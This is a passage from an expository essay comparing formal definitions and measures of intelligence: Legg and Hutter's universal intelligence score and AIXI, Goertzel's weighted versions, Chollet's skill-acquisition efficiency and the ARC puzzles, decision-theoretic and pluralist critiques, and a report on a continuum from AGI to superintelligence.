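where *P*(μ, *g*) is the probability of facing goal *g* in environment μ, and *V* is how well the agent achieves that goal there. Υ is roughly the case in which *P* comes from program length. In the example with 20 lamps, Υ gives an arbitrary pattern about a millionth of the weight of "all lamps on". If a theatre needs one particular pattern for 30% of its scenes, Goertzel's version lets that pattern have a weight of 0.3.

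The formula specifies no goal and works with any distribution. It stops being neutral once someone chooses a distribution, but that choice is explicit, whereas Υ's weighting of goals is implicit in the reference machine. An agent's own final goal matters as much as before. An agent whose only goal is to press left does badly unless the distribution happens to favour pressing left.

Goertzel also defined an "efficient" version, which adjusts an agent's score for the computing resources it uses. If the score is divided by those resources, an agent that scores 0.2 with one unit of computation ranks above an agent that scores 0.8 with 100 units, because their adjusted scores are 0.2 and 0.008. Dividing would also rank the small-brained rat in Legg and Hutter's example above the human whose abilities it matches, a result Legg and Hutter had argued against.

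A further measure, the "degree of generality", separates general from narrow AI. Υ alone can't do this, because two agents can have the same total even if one earns it in a single environment and the other across hundreds.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to measuring intelligence by performance, since a programmer can raise performance by adding built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a table could store a good move for each of billions of positions in a video game and treat a new position like the most similar one it has. With enough examples, the table could play very well but would be useless at anything else. Legg and Hutter said that they didn't care whether an agent was a table. Chollet attributed the intelligence to whatever process produced the table, and considered a program that records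 an engineer's solution no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

He also disagreed with Υ's single absolute scale and compared intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can climb mountains, swim across lakes and play basketball, none of which shaped human evolution, but would die quickly on Venus. Human thinking is likewise both broad and specialised. People can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point. He cited the No Free Lunch theorem in support and called aiming for general intelligence in an absolute sense "conceptually unsound".

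The route example shows how far Υ is from a human scale. A program that rewards short routes and one that rewards long routes differ by about one instruction, so Υ gives them about the same weight, though only one of them suits people. This does not prove that an absolute scale is impossible, since a specialised creature can still rank on it, perhaps low. Chollet's better argument is that the value of one range of tasks over another is "entirely subjective". Theorems by Hibbard and by Leike and Hutter support this argument by showing how much Υ's ranking depends on a choice the theory leaves open.

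His own definition of intelligence is "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. He separates the system that learns from the skill program that it produces. During training, these steps repeat:

1. The system writes a skill program without seeing the next situation.
2. The task presents the situation and the program responds.
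3. The task scores the response and gives the system feedback, which may be incomplete.
4. The system updates itself.

The last program then faces new situations without further help from the system, and its average score is its skill. The procedure that trains a neural network would be the system, and the finished network would be the skill program. In outline, the formula is

$$\text{intelligence}=\underset{T}{\text{average}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\times\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

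The average is taken over the tasks *T* in the chosen scope and over the possible courses of training for each. The factor θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value of solving it. Priors are what the system knew about the task before training, and experience is what it learned during training. Generalisation difficulty is higher the further the final test departs from the training. For example, two systems might solve a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, both starting with priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.15 and the second needs 0.9, their fractions are 2 and 0.5, so the first counts as four times as intelligent on this task.

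Chollet gave up neutrality about tasks. He called the values ω the "subjective frame of reference" of the definition, and suggested giving no value to tasks irrelevant to people if the aim is to measure human-like intelligence. His formula also assumes that the system tries to write programs with high scores, and he did not model why it would. A system that learns quickly but chooses to write only bad programs gets a low score, as the reward-avoider does under Υ. The formula still depends on the choice of reference machine, because it uses program lengths on a fixed universal Turing machine.

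*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet, points out that he proves no theorems with this formalism and calls the exercise unconvincing. Much of what we know about Υ, including its defects, comes from theorems, so Chollet's formula is harder to trust without them.

Researchers know Chollet's definition mainly through ARC, a set of puzzles he designed to go with it. A solver sees a few grids with their transformed versions and has to transform a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people may be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a tight definition may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differ in efficiency by more than a factor of 1,000, and takes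 this as support for Chollet's approach. The result does show that accuracy alone misses large differences between systems. But the survey compares cost with performance, while Chollet's formula counts knowledge and experience, so a cheap system may still have needed a lot of training.

### Doubts about preferring simple environments

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, criticized the weighting of environments by simplicity. The two econometricians welcomed judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but not the appeal to Ockham's razor. They argued that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently, and they knew of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be true. The justifications of simplicity in machine learning concern computation and reliable prediction,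 and do not assume that the truth is simple. Nature contains both simple and complex things, such as particles and galaxies.

The complaint about vagueness doesn't quite apply to Υ, because simplicity has an exact meaning there once someone chooses the reference machine. The complexity of galaxies is also weak evidence against short programs, because a short program can produce a very complicated result, such as the digits of π. But the objection that nobody has justified the weights as probabilities is serious, and it applies to every reference machine.

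Dominitz and Manski would start from decision theory, in which a decision maker has a set of possible actions, a set of possible states of the world, and a welfare function that scores each action in each state. Υ fits the Bayesian form of the theory, in which each state has a probability and the best action has the highest average welfare. Two other rules need no probabilities. Maximin picks the action with the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest shortfall from the best action in the same state is smallest.

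In the earlier example, action A gives 0.4 in both environments, while action B gives 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The first environment has a weight of 3/4.

| Criterion | Action A | Action B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.4 | 0.25 | A |
| Worst case | 0.4 | 0 | A |
| Largest regret | 0.6 | 0.4 | B |

Neither worst-case reward nor largest regret can simply replace the weights in Υ, because all agents would tie under either rule. Some computable environments never give any reward, so every agent's worst case is 0. For regret, consider environments that give a total reward of 1 to an agent whose first 20 moves spell out a password, and nothing to any other agent. With two possible moves at each step, there are about a million passwords, and any agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing the one it is least likely to try. Its largest regret is therefore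 at least 0.999999, and longer passwords bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

The rules become useful only with a smaller set of states. Dominitz and Manski describe intelligence as a general ability to specify a realistic set of possible states, neither ruling out too much without evidence nor ignoring credible information. For example, if 67% of people answer a survey and 60% of those say yes, the share of the whole population that would say yes is somewhere between 40% and 73%. A bigger survey with the same response rate can't narrow this range. The simplest assumption, that nonrespondents would answer the same way, gives exactly 60%, but nothing in the data supports it. AIXI has the same difficulty with an action it has never tried.

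Their account is more neutral about goals than Υ, since decision theory takes the decision maker's preferences as given and intelligence lies in the beliefs. But the account yields no score, and they concede that calling the set "realistic" moves the vagueness from one word to another.

### Whether one scale can rank all minds

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a deeper objection from pluralists, who think that there are many capacities, each tied to its own setting, and that no common scale can rank them. Realists, by contrast, think that intelligence is a single capacity that we can compare across all systems. The paper cites AIXI and Υ as examples of realism, because adding up values from different environments assumes that the values are comparable.

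A desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This works in a featureless desert but would fail in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides seeds, remembers thousands of places. A realist can reply that all these animals are solving the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, by different methods. A pluralist answers that observers impose the description "path planning", and that an ant and a human face different problems.

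The ant is weaker evidence against Υ than it may appear, because Υ allows different agents to be best in different environments and would treat the ant as a specialist, as it does Deep Blue. Leike and Hutter's proofs give pluralists a better argument, since they show that no ranking of two deterministic agents that ever act differently holds for every choice of universal machine. Agents can still be ranked under a stated choice of weights, just as a decathlon has a winner although nobody has found the correct way to weigh a javelin throw against a hurdles race.

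Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism also has a problem. If intelligence is any strategy that works in its own setting, every surviving species counts as intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They present realism and pluralism as ends of a spectrum. They also list ARC among the realist projects, although Chollet rejects an absolute scale, so a researcher can accept part of realism without the rest.

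Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the word "intelligence" and measuring a model's "generality" instead. They start with its expected performance over a chosen distribution of tasks, which has the same form as Υ, with the chosen distribution replacing the simplicity weights. They add a second quantity, the reciprocal of the spread of a model's successes over levels of difficulty, because two models can have the same average when one fails on trivial tasks and the other on the hardest.

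Taken alone, the second quantity can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves everything up to difficulty 10. By their formula the spreads are about 0.29 and 9.1, so the weaker model is rated about 32 times as general. Ranking the stronger model higher therefore depends on the average over tasks, which in turn depends on who chose the tasks.

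### Six definitions compared

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compared six proposed definitions of intelligence that would cover both people and machines. He judged them by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's four tests, which Wang had also used. The candidates were IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, success across environments (where he places Legg and Hutter's definition), efficient learning, and prediction.

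Chen rated the environmental definition highly for simplicity, but found it too broad and too hard to test, since nobody can try every environment. He took it to be about adaptation and objected that tardigrades (tiny animals that survive freezing) and viruses with several hosts would then count as intelligent. This objection applies better to the word "adaptation" than to Υ, because a tardigrade can survive in many places and still earn very little reward in most of Υ's environments. Chen also objected that the definition neglects planning, but in Legg and Hutter's playground slide example, an agent that plans scores higher.

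Chen argues that intelligence can't be defined as efficient learning, because children learn some things faster than adults and intelligence would then decline with age. Learning curves can also cross, as when one student is ahead until both have mastered 90% of a subject and then falls behind. Chen says that the definition assumes unlimited data, but Chollet's formula divides by experience because more data can increase skill.

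Chen preferred to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. AIXI similarly combines a predictor with a rule for choosing actions. Benefit has to be judged by some standard, so including it in the definition brings back the question of whose goals count.

### A continuum from human-level AI to AIXI

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the definition more loosely in their 2026 report on AI beyond the human level. They describe a continuum of intelligence with AIXI at the top. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies far above that level. Their example is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology,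 while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. They argue that exact thresholds are unnecessary because Υ varies continuously.

They say that their use of the score is "not literal". The score gives them a direction and an upper limit, and human performance defines the stages below that limit. The human standard rises as people get better tools, which was one reason Legg and Hutter avoided a relative score in 2007. The 2010 date keeps the standard fixed.

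The report assumes a significant difference in Υ between AGI and ASI, which doesn't follow from their descriptions. Suppose that ASI performs perfectly on a million tasks that people care about, that AGI scores zero on all of them, and that each takes at least 100 bits to describe. Together, those tasks add less than $10^{-24}$ to ASI's Υ. A significant difference would have to come from environments unrelated to the descriptions.

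Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. A strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Weighting is close to what Goertzel proposed in 2010, and it requires someone to judge what will interest people.

### Comparing AIXI with a trained model

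A language model trained on much of the internet would easily outperform a newly started AIXI at answering questions in English, because AIXI starts with no knowledge of the language. Genewein and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because AIXI is a learning algorithm. In their view, its proper counterpart is the model's architecture together with its training algorithm, and the test should count reward over a whole lifetime of learning. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same training data.

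In the two-button example, one environment gives a reward of 0.01 for each left press over 100 rounds, and the other gives the same for each right press. A model trained only where left presses are rewarded, and then frozen, always presses left. Two learners switch buttons after an unrewarded press. One has no data and happens to try right first, and the other has seen the training data, so it starts with left.

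| Agent | Left pays | Right pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, frozen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Learner without the data | 0.99 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Learner with the data | 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

On a benchmark that contains only the first environment, the frozen model beats the learner without data. Once the learner has the same data, it matches the frozen model in that environment and does much better in others. Real language models can adapt within a conversation, so they are less rigid than the frozen model, but Genewein and colleagues count continual learning among the clear limitations of language models.

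The argument holds if the aim is to compare ways of learning, but the definition of Υ doesn't require it. A trained model turns histories into actions, so it has a score like any other agent, and AIXI scores at least as high without any training data. The 2026 remark distinguishes talent from prior knowledge, which the formula does not, and so is closer to Chollet's separation of the learning system from the skill program it produces.

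Giving AIXI the same data is also not straightforward, because AIXI learns from a history of its own actions and the observations and rewards that follow, and internet text is not such a history. Someone would have to decide how to enter the text, perhaps as one very long first observation. Genewein and colleagues note elsewhere that watching others can be insufficient for learning to make decisions.

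They accept that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on any particular set of benchmarks, but write that AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the set grows towards all computable tasks. This is true if the weighting of tasks in the growing set also approaches that of AIXI's reference machine, since AIXI has the highest average under those weights and no others. Adding more tasks of human interest doesn't produce those weights.

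Legg and Veness's test made the right kind of comparison by the 2026 report's standard, because its agents had to learn each environment from scratch. C-test ONE ranks already trained language models, so its scores reflect their training data as well as how well they learned from it.
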